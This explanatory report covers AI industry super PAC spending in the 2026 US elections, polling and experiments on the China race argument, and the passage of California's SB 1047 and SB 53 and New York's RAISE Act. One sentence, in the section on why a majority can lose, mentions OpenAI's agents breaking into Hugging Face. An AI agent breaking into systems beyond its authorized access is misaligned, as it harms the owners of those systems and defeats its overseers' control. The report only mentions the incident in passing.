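### How super PACs reach legislators they never meet

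A super PAC is a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate its spending with them. Its managers can influence legislators without meeting them, because legislators can see what happened to other politicians the super PAC opposed.

The AI industry copied this approach from Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes the method as collecting a huge amount of money, punishing candidates who want unwelcome rules, and rewarding friends in both parties. Fairshake took credit after Senator Sherrod Brown lost his seat in 2024. Brian Armstrong, head of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, said that being against crypto was "a good way to end your career".

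A super PAC can discourage many legislators by paying to attack only a few. Suppose fifty legislators are considering voting for a safety bill, and a super PAC can afford to attack five of them, lowering each target's chance of re-election by 20 percentage points. Nobody knows who the five will be, so each of the fifty faces an average loss of two points. A legislator who cares deeply about the bill will accept that risk, but one who mildly favors it may decide to work on something else, even if no lobbyist has used competition with China or any other argument to persuade him.

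The threat depends on a reputation for winning, which super PACs can inflate. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) describes a technique it calls "back the winners," in which a PAC gives modest help to candidates who were going to win anyway and then advertises its success rate. In 2026 Fairshake claimed a rate of about 92%. White found that its candidates won all 74 races in which they were favorites but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. Brown won despite the $64 million the crypto industry spent to keep him out of the Senate.

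### What the AI committees raised and spent

Leading the Future, the largest AI super PAC, started in August 2025 with reported backing of more than $100 million, much of which it had not yet received. In its federal filing for the rest of that year, Leading the Future (2026) reported receiving $50.3 million and spending $11.0 million. By the end of March 2026 it had raised $75.5 million, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026). Nearly all of it came from four people: Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and Greg Brockman of OpenAI and his wife Anna, who gave $12.5 million each.

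*Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that another $25 million from Brockman would have brought the total to about $100 million, but he withdrew it after OpenAI staff objected. It also reports that the super PAC received no donations in the third quarter. By mid-October, the super PAC and its affiliates had spent $28.4 million and still had over $20 million.

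The Leading the Future network has separate super PACs for Republicans and Democrats, which lets it support allies in both parties. Its nonprofit, Build American AI, doesn't have to disclose its donors, according to Citation Needed. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarizes Sledge's analysis, reports that the network sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, and that a watchdog group alleges this breaks disclosure rules.

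Meta set up its own super PACs, one for California and another for candidates in other states. The New York Times reported in February 2026 that the company planned to spend $65 million on state politicians friendly to AI. Targeting state legislatures makes sense for a company that wants fewer state AI laws, and the same amount of money has much more effect in a state race than in a Senate race.

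The stated purpose of Leading the Future, a super PAC network, included opposing policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority". Its leaders also said that the RAISE Act, the New York safety bill that Assemblymember Alex Bores co-wrote, would help China. But when Bores ran for Congress, the network's advertisements to Democratic voters attacked him for having worked at Palantir, whose software immigration agents use. A super PAC that wants to punish the author of a safety law can attack him on whatever issue hurts him most, without having to win an argument about safety laws. If the donors believed the race argument, it had already helped persuade them to fund the network.

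Groups that want stronger safeguards also had money to spend. One of them, Public First, is a network with significant backing from Anthropic. Amodei gave it $1 million, and Anthropic gave millions to an associated nonprofit on the condition that the money not go to elections. In October, Public First gave $3 million to a super PAC supporting the congressional campaign of Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047. Tomorrow Together, a newer group, announced $4 million in spending, and Guardrails Alliance spent $1.2 million against candidates whom Leading the Future supported.

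### The 2026 elections

The two main networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, by Sledge's count. More than two fifths of that, $21.3 million, went to the June Democratic primary in New York's 12th district, where Bores was running. Leading the Future spent a little over $8 million against him. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, puts Public First's spending for him at about $15 million, though Sledge's total implies about $13 million. Bores lost, although by either figure the networks spent more supporting him than opposing him.

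The table shows the results of the races with the most complete figures available. Several of the sums come from White (2026), *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*.

| Race | Main AI spending | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York 12th district, Democratic primary | Leading the Future, about $8 million against Bores; Public First, $13–15 million for him | Bores lost to Micah Lasher |
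| South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future network, $4.1–4.8 million for Darline Graham (Republican) | Graham lost |
| North Carolina 1st district | Leading the Future, $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (Republican) in her primary; Guardrails Alliance, $612,000 against her in November | Buckhout won the nomination but lost in November |
| Colorado 8th district | Public First, $600,000 against Gabe Evans (Republican) | Evans lost |
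| Alabama 2nd district | Public First, $960,000 for Rhett Marques (Republican) in his primary | Marques won the nomination but lost in November |
| Nebraska, Senate | Public First, $263,000 for Pete Ricketts (Republican) in his primary | Ricketts won |

After the primaries, Leading the Future became cautious. It spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. As of late October, only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Some of Leading the Future's choices are hard to connect to its purpose. Hashim and Irwin found that it spent $200,000 supporting Representative Nathaniel Moran, a co-sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act.

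These results are a poor test of what campaign money can do. Democrats took both houses of Congress and won Senate seats in states as Republican as Kansas and Texas. In the closest races, most of the Republicans whom either AI network supported lost. Graham might well have lost with twice the money, and the candidates in safe seats would have won with none. Less than 0.5% of voters in a New York Times/Siena poll named AI or data centers as their most important issue, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *Was this the AI election?*

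The money also exposed the candidates it supported to attack, which its donors can't have wanted. *The AI Election* (2026), by Tech Oversight, a group that campaigns against Big Tech, counted 136 federal and gubernatorial races in which Democrats or their allies ran advertisements about holding the tech industry to account. One of the advertisements attacked Buckhout for having the AI super PAC's support. Candidates who expect such attacks may prefer not to have the help. In October, Altman himself said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

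Defeating a candidate who supported safety rules didn't always help opponents of those rules. Leading the Future spent money against Bores, but Lasher, who beat him, had also campaigned on AI safety and later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies. Bores said afterwards that the spending had raised the profile of AI as an issue.

Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, expects members of Congress to fear the industry's super PACs less now that Leading the Future has lost the only competitive general election race it entered. In the invented example above, if legislators believe an attack would lose them 5 points rather than 20, their average loss falls from two points to half a point, and far fewer would drop a bill over it. Hashim favors regulation, but the reasoning is sound for Congress. A state legislator who is thinking of sponsoring the next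 RAISE Act might still be deterred by the example of Bores, who lost after $8 million in attacks even though his allies spent more.

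## Whether the argument persuades voters and legislators

The advertisements against Bores were about Palantir, so his defeat can't show whether the race argument works on voters. Polls and experiments are better evidence. A poll that asks people to choose between safety rules and a lead over China measures which they prefer, but not whether the argument changed their minds. If 60% choose safety, the argument may have failed, or it may have lowered support from 80%. An experiment can measure the argument's effect by showing it to some people and comparing their answers with those of people who didn't see it.

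### Polls that offer a choice

The polling firm Change Research surveyed 2,702 registered voters on April 3–7, 2026. A majority preferred stricter AI rules even if the United States might lose its lead to China as a result, according to *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026). More Republicans favored regulation than opposed it, even with the question worded this way. In the firm's March 2025 survey of 2,299 voters, a majority also preferred stricter rules even if they made American companies less competitive globally, but most wanted to keep America's lead and slow China down. In a February 2026 survey of 1,741 voters, 70% thought AI would make their lives somewhat or very different within five years, and more of them expected a change for the worse than for the better.

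Other pollsters have offered respondents similar choices since at least 2024. That June, the AI Policy Institute, a nonprofit that wants more cautious AI development, surveyed 1,040 Americans and gave the results to TIME. Fox News polled 1,001 registered voters in December 2025 (Balara, *Voters say go slow on AI development*, 2025). Gallup and Eric Schmidt's Special Competitive Studies Project jointly surveyed adults. In May, POLITICO's *Poll* (2026) divided Trump's 2024 voters into those who identify with his MAGA movement and those who don't.

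| Poll | Safety option | Speed option | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute, June 2024 | Use the US advantage to stop any country from building a powerful AI system, through safety restrictions and testing | Build powerful AI as fast as possible to gain a decisive advantage over China | 50% to 23% |
| Fox News, December 2025 | Develop AI carefully to manage potential risks | Advance rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% to 20% |
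| Gallup | Keep rules for safety and data security, even if AI develops more slowly | Develop AI as quickly as possible, even with fewer such rules | 80% to 9% |
| POLITICO, May 2026, non-MAGA Trump voters | Make AI safe and well regulated, even if China develops faster | Develop AI as quickly as possible to beat China, even with fewer safeguards | 54% for safety |
| POLITICO, May 2026, MAGA Trump voters | Same | Same | 42% to 42% |

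Respondents favor safety by a wide margin when the question mentions little or no drawback. Fox stated no drawback to the careful option, and Gallup mentioned some loss of speed but not China. The tie comes from a question that spelled out the drawbacks of both options and was put to Trump's most loyal supporters, so either the wording or the choice of voters could explain it. Change Research also stated the drawback of safety and still found a majority for it, which suggests that the choice of voters mattered a good deal.

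In May 2026, Fox asked 1,002 voters a different question, which did not mention China. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports that 80% put protecting the public first and 19% put promoting innovation first, almost exactly the December result. If naming China had a large effect on voters, the December figure for safety would probably have been lower, but the two questions differ too much to isolate that effect.

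People are less willing to slow down AI development than to accept rules on it. In another POLITICO poll, from September 2026, 63% of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but they were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and potentially fall behind (Goddard, 2026, *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*).

Most of these questions are worded as if safety means giving up some of the US lead over China. The main state bills of 2025 would probably reduce that lead by only days. Someone who chooses safety even if China gets ahead has accepted a much larger loss than those bills would cause, while a person who prefers speed might not object to the bills.

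### Wording and sponsors

Pollsters get more hawkish answers when they ask only about American leadership in AI. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports a survey of 3,488 adults on June 22–28, 2026. In it, 43% said it was extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in AI, 34% somewhat important, and 22% not too important or not at all. The share who said extremely or very important was 54% among Republicans and 34% among Democrats, and more than twice as high among people over 65 as among those under 30. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports a survey of 2,000 people that spring, in which 72% rated American leadership at six or more on a scale from zero to ten. RAND concluded that the public agreed with the White House that AI was a race the country must win.

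Neither Pew nor RAND asked what people would give up for the lead, so a lobbyist who cites these figures against a safety bill is overstating what they show. AP-NORC, a polling center run by the Associated Press and a research institute at the University of Chicago, asked people in one survey how important several goals were for the government. About eight in ten said keeping AI under human control was extremely or very important, and slightly under half said the same of competing with China (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

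Even poll answers about which country is ahead in AI depend on the wording of the question. Pew found that 36% of Americans thought China was more advanced in AI and only 12% thought the United States was. The same month, Dahlkamp (2026), in *People around the world see a winner on AI*, reported a poll in which just over half of Americans saw their own country as the dominant AI superpower. Pew let people answer that the two were about equal or that they weren't sure, and half of them did. "Dominant" may also make people think of big companies more than of the best technology. Many Americans think the United States has already lost the lead that companies warn about losing. That belief might make the warning useless or more urgent, and nobody seems to have tested which.

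Poll sponsors can write questions that favor their side. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI safeguards, commissioned a Morning Consult survey of 750 Republican voters on May 8–10, 2026. In its *National Tracking Poll* (2026), 71% wanted the law to require independent security testing of the most advanced systems, 17% preferred voluntary testing by the companies, and 12% wanted no testing standards. That question was fair, although it didn't mention China. Another asked how the government should approach risky AI systems, and offered a review like the one for new medicines, government approval before release, or "neither". It offered no lighter form of oversight, and 91% chose one of the first two options. A third described an agreement in favorable terms, with Trump forcing China to accept American rules on AI, and 77% said they would support it.

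TechNet, a technology industry association, used the same polling firm in November 2025 for its *National Tracking Poll* (2025), in which 71% of 1,978 registered voters preferred a single national policy on AI development to fifty state policies. TechNet did not tell them what the national policy would contain, or whether states could act while Congress did nothing. The AI Policy Institute asked about state action in June 2026 for *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). Of its 1,007 likely voters, only 16% would bar states from regulating AI, while 50% would let states act until Congress did and 20% would let them set their own rules indefinitely. The two results are compatible, since a voter can want one good national law and still object to having no law in the meantime, so a legislator who sees only one of them will misjudge what voters want.

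TechNet also reworded a finding in its summary. In the survey, 68% of voters agreed that state and local authorities may lack the knowledge to find security flaws and should not set "national security standards" for AI. The summary left out "national", which turned a statement that is easy to agree with into a much broader one about state power.

Wording changed the AI Policy Institute's own results by 19 points. Support for federal oversight was 78% when the alternative was no regulation, and 59% when pollsters asked only whether people supported national-security testing. Even the lowest figure was a majority, but the institute wrote all the questions and drew its sample from people who had signed up for online surveys. Surveys by sponsors without an obvious interest in the result are better evidence. Schmidt's group, which has pressed for American leadership in AI, co-sponsored the survey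 with the 80% to 9% result, and Fox's audience leans Republican.

### What happens when voters hear the argument

The closest thing to a test of the race argument on voters is a May 2024 survey for America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling project linked to former House Speaker Newt Gingrich. The pollsters asked 2,000 registered voters online whether they preferred policies that let Americans develop AI as quickly as possible or limited its development. They then told respondents that slowing AI down could lead to China and its Communist Party becoming the world leader, and asked whether that or rapid development at home was the greater risk to Americans. After asking how much respondents trusted the party to comply with an agreement to limit AI, they repeated the first question.

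In America's New Majority Project's *Rapid Development of AI Technology & the Chinese Threat* (2024), support for limits fell from 66% to 50%, and support for developing AI as quickly as possible rose from 19% to 33%. Support for speed rose by 16 points among Republicans and 12 points among Democrats. The increase varied more by age than by party. Support for speed rose from 14% to 30% among baby boomers and older voters, but only from 34% to 35% among Generation Z.

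This is a large effect for two questions to produce, and it is probably larger than the argument's effect in ordinary life. Respondents did not hear the other side's reply. People who have just called China the greater risk may want to sound consistent, and those who hear the same question twice may guess what the pollster is after. The survey also had no control group that answered the question twice without hearing about China in between. The sponsor, America's New Majority Project, advised its readers that the Chinese threat "can soften support for restrictions" but that rapid development was still a minority position.

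Voters in TechNet's poll also answered the question about national or state policy twice. After the first time, they answered twelve more questions, most of which included arguments for a national standard and several of which mentioned China or foreign competitors. Support for a single national policy rose only from 71% to 75%, though it may not have had much room to rise. The repeated question was also about who should make the rules, not how strict they should be.

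Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe ran a proper experiment on messages about an arms race with China, and published it in 2019. As Centre for the Governance of AI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* describes it, everyone read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race with China was beginning. A control group read nothing more. The other three groups read a short news article:

- One article urged heavy investment in AI to stay ahead of China and quoted a senior National Security Council official.
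- Another warned that the arms race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war and quoted Elon Musk.
- The last gave the same warning but quoted Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people.

All four groups then said how much they agreed with two statements. The first was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if that made the arms race worse. The second was that the United States should work hard to cooperate with China, even if that meant giving up some advantages.

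The article about staying ahead of China had little effect on agreement with either statement. Only the article quoting Musk had a notable effect, reducing agreement with military investment by 27%. This is a little odd because the Hawking article carried the same warning about war. Musk may have been more convincing than Hawking, or the result may be due to chance. Three articles and two statements make six comparisons. In six independent tests at the usual 5% threshold, the chance of at least one false positive is about one in four.

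Zhang and Dafoe's experiment is often relevant to discussions of the race argument, but it didn't test that argument. They asked about military spending, not rules on developers. Even their control group had just read about an arms race, so the experiment could measure only the added effect of an article. It did show that people don't treat competition and cooperation as opposites. Responses to the statements about each were almost unrelated, with a correlation of −0.05, which fits Change Research's finding that voters want both a lead in AI and rules for it.

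In December 2025, for *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Lundgren and Tallberg asked 14,239 people in seven countries, including 2,012 Americans, to choose between pairs of hypothetical proposals for regulating AI. They varied whether each proposal favored safety or innovation, government or company control, and national or international rules. Across the seven countries, people chose proposals that favored safety 12 percentage points more often than ones that favored innovation, and the preference was among the strongest in the United States. Lundgren and Tallberg did not test whether this preference weakens when people are told that safety would help China.

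Engagious, a firm that tests political messages, ran focus groups in July and August 2026 in which conservative and liberal men and women reacted to scripts about AI. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that some conservative men raised the race argument, worrying that if the United States regulated itself, nothing would make China do the same. Most of those men wanted a binding international agreement, so the worry did not lead them to reject limits. Focus groups are too small to show how common that view is.

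Researchers do not yet seem to have published a randomized test of how the race argument affects support for a particular safety rule, with a control group and a reply from the other side. Political campaigns often run such tests privately, so Leading the Future or its opponents may already know how well the argument works.

### What legislators respond to

Legislators might react differently. Lundgren and Tallberg found that people with high incomes, good educations and professional jobs favored safety over innovation less strongly than others did, and most legislators fit that description.

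In late 2021, Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff worked with an AI think tank to email all of the roughly 7,300 US state legislators. They randomly assigned each legislator one of six messages, sent with an invitation to a webinar. Some messages told a story, such as one about growing competition between the US and China or one about the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a face recognition error. Others offered expert information, and the control messages only described the think tank. They recorded whether each legislator clicked on the material, registered for the webinar, or attended it (Schiff and Schiff 2024, *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important*).

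Schiff and Schiff (2023) found in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting* that stories increased legislators' engagement by 34% over the control messages, and expert information increased it by 28%. These are relative increases, so if 10% of legislators had responded to the control message, a 34% increase would bring that to 13.4%. Messages about ethics did as well as messages about economics and geopolitics among legislators of both parties. So a story about a mistaken arrest seems to get about as much of a legislator's attention as a story about China.

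Clicks on Schiff and Schiff's emails don't show how a legislator would vote, and an assistant may have made some of them. The emails did not ask anyone to oppose a rule because of China. Schiff and Schiff also sent them a year before ChatGPT's release, when few legislators had a position on AI. Legislators in states that had not yet passed AI laws were more likely to engage, which suggests that outside groups have the most influence where legislators know least. That would help anyone who writes to them first, including supporters of safety rules.

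*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of 524 elected county, municipal and township officials in 2022 and 504 in 2023. Support for regulating AI rose from 56% to 74% overall and from 43% to 68% among Republicans. But 52% felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI, and only 30% felt adequately informed. The researchers did not present the race argument to the officials. These officials also don't vote on state or federal bills, and 57% thought they were unlikely to face any decision about AI in the next few years.

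For Congress, the evidence is mostly anecdotal. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, told Transformer that in Washington you can "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". She has watched the process closely, but her impression may be skewed because people remember the bills that invoked China and passed better than the ones that invoked it and failed. *Setting the Agenda for AI*, a doctoral dissertation on American AI policy, offers more systematic evidence. It finds that federal policymakers did pay attention to social and ethical questions, but treated them partly as matters of innovation and geopolitical competition.

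### Why a majority can lose

Two thirds of Americans wanted more regulation of AI in October 2026 and 12% wanted less, according to Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). But people ranked AI behind inflation and the economy. In a survey of 3,008 registered voters in May and June 2026, 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction was likely but did not name AI as a top issue, according to Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026).

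In a district of 100,000 voters who shared the views of Navigator's respondents, 66,000 would want more regulation. If one in a hundred of those would change their vote over the issue, a legislator who opposed a safety bill could lose 660 votes. A company that could turn 1,000 votes against a supporter of the bill with advertisements about crime or taxes would be a greater threat, even though hardly anyone in the district agreed with it about AI.

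Voters also rarely know what is in a bill. A legislator can vote to exempt most developers from a testing law, support what is left, and truthfully say she voted to regulate AI. The people who notice the exemption and call her office work for companies, trade associations and advocacy groups. *Is technology governance changing* (2024) found that the public influenced what policymakers paid attention to in AI only when people discussed its economic side, and had no special influence on attention to ethics.

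The race argument can therefore succeed without persuading most voters. A legislator who already wants to oppose a bill, because of donors, ideology or honest doubts about the drafting, needs a reason she can give in public, and protecting the country from China sounds more respectable than protecting a company's profits. The argument also works best on voters who matter to some legislators. A Republican who fears a primary challenge has to think about MAGA voters, who split evenly in POLITICO's poll, and about older voters, who moved furthest toward favoring speed in the Gingrich-linked survey.

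The majority can still win when enough people care. The Institute for Family Studies' *Trump voters in red states oppose AI accelerationism* reports that Trump voters in Republican states say they would oppose Republican candidates who push to speed AI up. The institute campaigns against that policy, and people who say in a survey about AI that they'll vote on the issue often vote on something else. But senators don't always side with the industry. In 2025 they voted 99–1 against a moratorium that would have stopped states from enforcing certain AI laws for a fixed period. Dramatic incidents can make people care more. When Engagious added the story of OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face to its script, conservatives who had dismissed AI executives' warnings as fearmongering began to take the danger seriously. Most of them had never heard of the incident.

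## State safety laws in California and New York

Legislators in California and New York passed all three main state bills on frontier models by wide margins. The California Senate passed SB 1047 by 29–9 in August 2024, according to Senator Scott Wiener's office (*Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*). It passed the successor bill, SB 53, by 29–8 in September 2025 (LegiScan, *CA SB53*, 2025). Both houses of New York's legislature had passed the RAISE Act that June.

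The bills' opponents had more success with the governors. Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, his administration helped negotiate the less strict SB 53, and Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act only after legislators agreed to weaken it.

### SB 1047 before and after its amendments

Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. His early text would have created a state office, the Frontier Model Division, and required developers to certify their compliance to it under penalty of perjury. It would also have let the attorney general sue a developer for careless safety practices before anyone was harmed.

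In August, Wiener amended the bill to remove the new office, the threat of perjury and much of the attorney general's power to sue before any harm had occurred. Anthropic had suggested several of these changes. *California weakens bill to prevent AI disasters before final vote* (Zeff, 2024) quotes Wiener as saying he believed the amendments had addressed "the core concerns expressed by Anthropic and many others in the industry". He had already changed the bill to accommodate open-source developers.

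According to a later summary by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), the final bill would still have required a developer to have a safety protocol, protection against theft and a way to shut the whole system down before training a frontier model. Before release, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause critical harm, and could not have released it if it posed an unreasonable risk. Outside auditors would have checked the developer's compliance, and companies that rent out large computing clusters would have had to find out whether a customer meant to train such a model. A developer whose model caused harm or an imminent threat could have faced a fine of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train it, or 30% for a repeat offense. For a model that just met the bill's $100 million threshold, the maximum fines would have been about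 $10 million and $30 million.

Under SB 1047, a developer would have judged for itself whether a model was safe enough, without waiting for government approval, though a court might later have disagreed. The bill would probably still have caused some delay, because a cautious company might have held a model back while its lawyers and engineers debated what counted as an unreasonable risk. The duties that applied before training could also have delayed work on the next model, but a company could have reused most of its safety protocol.

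### Who brought up China

The campaign website that Transformer says Andreessen Horowitz funded made the simplest version of the race argument. OpenAI made a different version in its letter to Wiener of August 21, 2024, saying it supported federal rules that would keep the United States ahead (OpenAI, 2024). According to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024), Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, argued that only a "clear federal framework" would preserve the American advantage over rivals such as China. NDTV's *OpenAI Says California's Controversial AI Bill Will Hurt Innovation* reports that the letter also warned of "broad and significant" consequences for competitiveness and national security.

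OpenAI objected to a state making the rule instead of the federal government. American developers would have needed just as long to comply with a federal law that imposed the same duties as SB 1047, so the argument works only if several states pass laws that conflict. Conflicting laws were a reasonable worry for the future, but in August 2024 no other state had a law comparable to SB 1047.

Senator Scott Wiener replied the same day, in his office's *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047* (2024), that OpenAI had not criticized any provision of the bill. He argued that the bill only asked developers to carry out safety evaluations they had already promised. On national security, he cited two supporters of the bill: Jack Shanahan, a retired general who had run the Pentagon's AI center, and Andrew Weber, a former assistant secretary of defense. Their support shows that not everyone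 with defense experience thought the bill would help China. But Wiener did not estimate the delay either.

Anthropic also believes the United States must stay ahead of China, but it reached a different conclusion about the bill. After Wiener adopted many of Anthropic's suggestions, Dario Amodei wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though he was not certain. The two companies therefore disagreed about whether the bill would affect the race with China much.

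California Democrats in Congress opposed the bill too. In an August 7 letter to Wiener, published by House Science Committee Democrats (2024), Representative Zoe Lofgren said that she rarely commented on state legislation but felt obliged to this time. Later that month, she and her colleagues objected to the bill's drafting, saying that its basic construction was flawed. Their opposition was still useful to business groups, because a Democratic governor can ignore a business lobby more easily than members of his own party. The US Chamber of Commerce's *Newsom Letter SB 1047* cites Lofgren's letter and a statement by Ro Khanna, another California Democrat.

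### Newsom's reasons for the veto

*SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024) does not mention China or any other rival country. It uses the word "race" once, where Newsom says adaptability matters "as we race to regulate a technology still in its infancy".

He objected mainly that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialized ones might turn out to be just as dangerous. He feared this would give the public a false sense of security. The bill also held large models to strict standards regardless of whether people used them for basic tasks or in high-risk settings. He wanted rules based on more evidence about what AI systems could do.

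Newsom noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies and warned that the bill might limit innovation, but neither point depends on a foreign rival. He also rejected the view, close to what OpenAI had argued, that California had no role in regulating AI's implications for national security.

Newsom could have left some of his reasons for vetoing SB 1047 out of his public veto message. San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* reports that 165 companies and organizations had registered their opposition to the bill. Some of them may have persuaded him in private that it would help China. If so, it is odd that he didn't mention such a respectable reason.

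### How SB 53 became lighter

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts for advice on regulating frontier models. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment led the group, which published its report in June 2025. Wiener already had a modest bill, SB 53, to protect whistleblowers and plan a public computing cluster called CalCompute. The Senate had passed that version 37–0. In July, Wiener added safety rules based on the experts' report, as MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* describes.

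The new bill, SB 53, required developers to publish their own safety plans, report on the risks of each new model and tell the state about serious incidents. It set no standard for how safe the models had to be. For example, a company had to disclose whether it could shut a model down, but it did not need to have that ability.

The Assembly's privacy committee strengthened the bill in mid-July, but legislators weakened it in late August and early September. The table compares the bill at its strongest with the law Newsom signed on September 29, 2025.

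| Provision | After the July amendments | As signed |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Every year from 2030 | None |
| Highest fine | $1 million, or $10 million for a repeat offense | $1 million |
| Yearly revenue above which the full duties apply | $100 million | $500 million |
| Theft of model weights | Developers report every case | Developers report only cases that lead to death or injury |
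| Risks from models used inside the company | Developers publish their assessments | Developers send the state a confidential summary |
| Whistleblower protections | Cover employees and contractors | Cover only employees responsible for safety risks |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | Same |

Under the law, a large developer must still comply with the safety plan it publishes and can be fined if it doesn't. But it can reduce the risk of a fine by promising less in the plan.

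The fine in SB 53 punishes a company for failing to publish, report or keep its promises. The signed text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), leaves duties under other laws in place, so victims could still sue for their injuries. It is therefore misleading to divide the maximum fine by the number of victims, as San Francisco Public Press does when it calculates $20,000 per victim for an event that kills or injures 50 people.

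### The stated reasons for the changes

In September, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote in its *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53* (2025) that legislators had narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". The analysis also prints a joint letter asking for further changes from the California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber) and two technology trade groups, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet. The groups called a $1 million fine excessive for what might be a paperwork error. They wanted 60 days to correct violations and more flexibility on the 15-day deadline. They also said that the whistleblower rules duplicated existing law and that the public summaries and confidential reports could expose trade secrets.

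In their letter, the trade groups used a Chinese company to argue that SB 53 should cover more developers, not that it would slow American companies down. They objected that the bill exempted small developers, and cited DeepSeek as proof that a small company could build a powerful and possibly dangerous model. The governor's experts had made the same point. The groups also feared that "foreign adversaries" might steal the risk assessments that companies sent to the state. That objection depends on there being a foreign rival, but better security at the state office would answer it without changing what developers must do.

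In July, the committee said that a revenue threshold of $100 million would avoid burdening startups. A later increase to $500 million limited the full duties to very large companies. San Francisco Public Press counts only five in the Bay Area: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI. The objection to the audits was that there were too few qualified auditors. The committee tried to address this by giving the profession until 2030 to grow, but the requirement was still dropped in September.

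OpenAI used the race argument more directly. OpenAI (2025), a letter to Newsom that August, repeated the company's March argument that Chinese companies would probably ignore state laws and benefit from "regulations that burden their US competitors with inconsistent standards". It asked Newsom to imagine the Space Race if such rules had burdened California's aerospace industry. OpenAI wanted California to treat companies that followed federal or international frameworks as complying with state law. The signed text includes a small part of this, allowing the state to accept equivalent federal rules on incident reporting. A legislator could support that change simply to spare companies from filing the same report twice.

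Office of Senate Floor Analyses (2025) prints another letter, in which the trade group Chamber of Progress warned that uncertainty about the law could push AI development "out of state or abroad". The group didn't say which country would benefit. It also attacked a $100 million threshold for computing costs, which was no longer in the bill.

No one made the race argument at the bill's last committee hearing, on September 11. According to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025), lobbyists for four business groups spoke against the bill, and none mentioned China. Joe Patterson, a Republican member, asked how the law would reach developers outside California. Wiener answered that it applied to any company doing business in the state, so local companies were at no disadvantage. His answer is stronger for competition with Texas than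 for competition with China, where California would struggle to collect a fine.

According to the public record, legislators weakened SB 53 because of objections about trade secrets, fines, small companies and overlapping laws, rather than competition with China. But the record is incomplete, and Wiener's staff told San Francisco Public Press they were unable to say who had proposed the individual edits or why. Wiener's spokesman did say that the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups and academics took part in the discussions, and that Anthropic gave technical help.

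Anthropic supported the final bill and cited competition among American companies as a reason to pass it. It told legislators that without a legal requirement, developers might cut back their safety and disclosure programs "in order to compete".

### What Newsom accepted in 2025

Newsom's signing of SB 53 casts some doubt on the reasons he gave for vetoing SB 1047. He had criticized the earlier bill for covering only the largest models. SB 53 focuses even more on size, because it uses the same computing threshold of 10^26 operations and applies its full duties only to companies that also have high revenue. It also doesn't distinguish between high-risk and ordinary uses of a model.

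The biggest change from the vetoed bill was that SB 53 required much less of developers. It did not require audits or the ability to shut models down, did not ban the release of dangerous models, and set much smaller fines. The simplest explanation for Newsom signing it is that the burdens on developers had mattered more to him than his veto message suggested. He could fairly reply that he had asked for evidence and had since received an expert report, and that SB 53 requires a state department to recommend updates to the law's definitions every year. But the experts had recommended outside assessments of developers and advised against thresholds based on a company's size, and SB 53 departs from their advice on both points.

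SB 53 was far weaker than SB 1047 but won the same 29 Senate votes, which also suggests that the concessions were made mainly to satisfy the governor. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* reports that Newsom's signing statement presented the law as a blueprint for other states in the absence of a comprehensive federal framework.

### The RAISE Act

State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores wrote New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act. An early version would have required large developers to write a safety protocol, protect whistleblowers and hire an independent auditor every year. Legislators removed the audits and the whistleblower rules before the final vote in June 2025.

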